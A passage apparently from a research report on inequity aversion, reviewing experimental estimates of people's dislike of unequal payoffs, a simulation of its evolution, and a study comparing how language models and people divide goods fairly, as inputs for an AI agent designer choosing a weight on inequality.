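Economics and business students were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose the most equal division. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it, while political attitudes made no detectable difference. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people who value efficiency choose to study economics, and that economics students learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations. A designer trained to value total welfare may choose a lower b than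 the people the agents act for would want.

Neither game completely isolates a concern for equality. When the poorest player chooses the most equal division, that player also ends up less far behind the others, so envy could explain the choice. When the middle player chooses it, the lowest payoff rises from 3 to 5, so a concern only for the worst-off could explain the choice.

When economics students played an ultimatum game first, the share choosing the largest total fell by 25 percentage points in the game with a middle chooser and by 15 in the other. Fehr and colleagues had expected this because they thought bargaining leads people to see each other as opponents. People who are about to negotiate may therefore care less about the total than people who are only dividing money.

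### Estimates of α and β

One possible value for b is the sum of people's dislike of being behind (α) and of being ahead (β). *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. Fehr and Charness report figures from another version of the analysis, with 297 estimates from 41 articles, and separate dictator games, where one person decides alone, from strategic games, where the other players can respond. In the table, positive numbers mean dislike for both parameters.

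| Estimate | α | β | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's original assumptions, average | 0.85 | 0.32 | **1.17** |
| Charness and Rabin's games | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, main estimate | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, corrected for publication bias | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Other version, all games | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Other version, dictator games | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
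| Other version, strategic games | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions give a sum above 1, in the range that rewards levelling down. They had chosen the values to match earlier ultimatum games, and 10 percent of their imagined population had an α of 4. The later averages are all below 1 but still above 1/3, so they would favour S over B in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

Nunnari and Pozzi give 95 percent intervals of 0.30 to 0.64 for α and 0.27 to 0.40 for β, so it is uncertain how far below 1 the true sum lies. If both were at the top of their range, the sum would be 1.04.

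The dictator games are probably a better guide for a designer than the strategic games. In a strategic game, someone who retaliates against unfair treatment can look like someone who dislikes being behind, a confusion that Charness and Rabin set out to remove. A designer who took b from strategic games might build people's resentment of unfair behaviour into the measure of a good outcome, even where nobody has behaved unfairly.

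People also differ widely from the average. About 40 percent of the estimates of α that Nunnari and Pozzi collected were zero or negative. Under Fehr and Schmidt's original assumptions, the α of the person who has less and the β of the person who has more would add up to more than 1 in about 43 percent of randomly matched pairs.

Students, who take part in many of these experiments, are also unusual. Fehr and Charness compare studies that use a common test to sort people into types. In the student samples, 7 to 12 percent disliked inequality in both directions, compared with 23 to 68 percent in broader samples. Selfish people made up 29 to 58 percent of the student samples and 5 to 20 percent of the broader ones.

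### Do people let the weaker party take extra?

Some of Charness and Rabin's games resemble the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game in that the weaker party can take something at the advantaged party's expense. The first player has less and can either keep the existing division or switch to an equal one. The second player states in advance whether they would accept the switch or retaliate.

| No taking | Taking, if accepted | First players who took | Taking, with retaliation | Second players who would retaliate |
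|---|---|---|---|---|
| (375, 1,000) | (400, 400) | 46% | (350, 350) | 11% |
| (375, 1,000) | (400, 400) | 61% | (250, 350) | 3% |
| (100, 1,000) | (125, 125) | 50% | (75, 125) | 34% |
| (450, 900) | (400, 400) | 15% | (200, 400) | 35% |

In the first three games, about half of the weaker players chose to take. Taking raised their own payoff by 25 if the other player accepted, and lowered the other player's by at least 600. When taking instead lowered the weaker player's payoff by 50, only 15 percent did it, although it would still have made the payoffs equal. Self-interest therefore seems to explain most of the decisions to take.

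Few second players would retaliate when it cost them 50, but about a third would when it was free. A wish for equality cannot explain the free retaliation, because retaliating makes an equal division unequal. Those who would not retaliate at a cost may still have thought the taking was unfair, but tolerated it because retaliating would only have increased their losses.

Each pair played only once, so a second player could not protect later payoffs by retaliating. Retaliation might be more common in a repeated game.

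People have a milder response to a selfish partner than retaliation. They stop making sacrifices for that partner, which Charness and Rabin call "concern withdrawal." When the first player had made no earlier choice, about half of second players gave up 25 to raise the first player's payoff from 400 to 750. When the first player had turned down 550 each to give them this option, only 7 percent in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley made the sacrifice. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has no such response, since it either follows the cooperative policy in full or retaliates.

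### How a dislike of inequality can spread

People can learn to dislike being ahead by seeing that someone else does. In an online ultimatum game, 200 Americans decided whether to accept offers on behalf of another player and, after each decision, learned what that player would have preferred. For half of them, this player often wanted to reject even offers of 70 or 90 percent of the money. Afterwards, when playing for themselves, these participants rejected such offers about 10 percentage points more often than before. The other participants, whose player wanted to accept generous offers, showed no such change.

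Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so the participants had learned to level down, giving up the whole total to remove the gap. Accepting an offer of 90 out of 100 gives a total of 100 and a gap of 80. A joint objective would favour rejecting it only if b, the weight on the gap, were above 1.25.

In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell describes a simulated bargaining game in which inequity-averse players do better than selfish ones and eventually replace them, although a dislike of inequality might be expected to put them at a disadvantage. In each of 50 rounds, two players divide 10 units by each demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5. They get what they demand if the demands add up to no more than 10, and nothing otherwise. They start with random beliefs about each other and learn from what the other demands. Selfish players want as many units as possible, while inequity-averse players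 value an outcome at their own units minus a quarter of the gap between the two players' units.

| Player | Average units against a selfish partner | Average units against an inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Inequity-averse | **236** | **234** |

Inequity-averse players collect more units with either kind of partner. If players who collect more also have more offspring or imitators, inequity aversion takes over the population. In further simulations with populations of 200, it did so in 990 of 1,000 runs.

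Two inequity-averse players reach a stable division after 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for two selfish players, so they waste fewer units on incompatible demands. Inequity-averse players are also less willing than selfish ones to settle for 2.5 units while their partner takes 7.5, so when a player of each type settles on an unequal division, it usually favours the inequity-averse player.

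Torsell cautions that the model includes only two types of player and one game, and that a dislike of inequality may be a handicap in other games. In the simulated game, an equal split uses all 10 units, so equality doesn't reduce the total. The simulation does not show whether inequity aversion would survive in a game like asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the equal outcome has the smaller total.

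### Language models dividing goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro with people who had answered the same questions in a 2007 experiment by Herreiner and Puppe. Each question stated how much each of a few people valued several indivisible goods, and asked for the fairest allocation. The researchers put each of the ten questions to each model 100 times.

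Their small example shows how the standards of fairness differ. Person 1 values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. Any good may be left unallocated.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Payoffs | Total | What the allocation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80, 40) | **120** | Largest total |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) | 110 | Highest payoff for the worse-off person |
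| Good 1 | Good 2 | (45, 40) | 85 | Neither prefers what the other has |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | (35, 35) | 70 | Equal payoffs |

The third allocation is envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's share. The test for envy compares shares using each person's own values, so it does not require comparable units, whereas a test for equal payoffs does. In this example, the equal payoffs (35, 35) are also wasteful, since both people would do better with (45, 65). Inequity-averse welfare ranks (35, 35) above (45, 65) only if b is above 2.

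According to Hosseini and Khanna, people often chose the allocation with the smallest gap in payoffs, while the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave envy-free answers 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent for people. Some questions included money that could make up for an unequal division of the goods, and people often used it that way, but GPT-4o was the only model that did.

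The models gave up total welfare for fairness in some cases. In two questions, all four, like people, tended to leave a less valued good unallocated so that nobody would envy anyone else. A low rate of equal payoffs therefore doesn't mean that a model ignores fairness. It may be applying a different standard, or it may prefer equality but fail to find the equal allocation among the many possible ones. With three people and six goods, there are 4,096 ways to give each good to one person or to nobody.

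The multiple-choice results support the second explanation for two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they could choose from a list of allocations, both consistently picked the most equal one. A designer who tested them only with lists would have overestimated how equally they divide goods when they have to work out the division themselves.

The models' answers also depended on the goal in the prompt. If the prompt did not ask for fairness, they tended to maximise total welfare. Telling a model to care about a particular kind of fairness did not reliably make it follow that standard, although GPT-4o was more consistent than the others. All four models changed their answers when they were one of the recipients, whereas people's answers did not change significantly.

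The comparison with people is limited because they answered all ten questions in one questionnaire, while each prompt contained only one, so only the people could compare cases. Both people and models were asked what was fairest, which may draw more attention to equality than asking them to choose an outcome, as Charness and Rabin asked their participants to do.

These four models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The task also had no partner who could defect or retaliate. The Cleanup results for Claude Opus 5.5 are more recent, but that game rewards cooperation, so they do not show whether the model would accept a smaller total in exchange for a more equal split.
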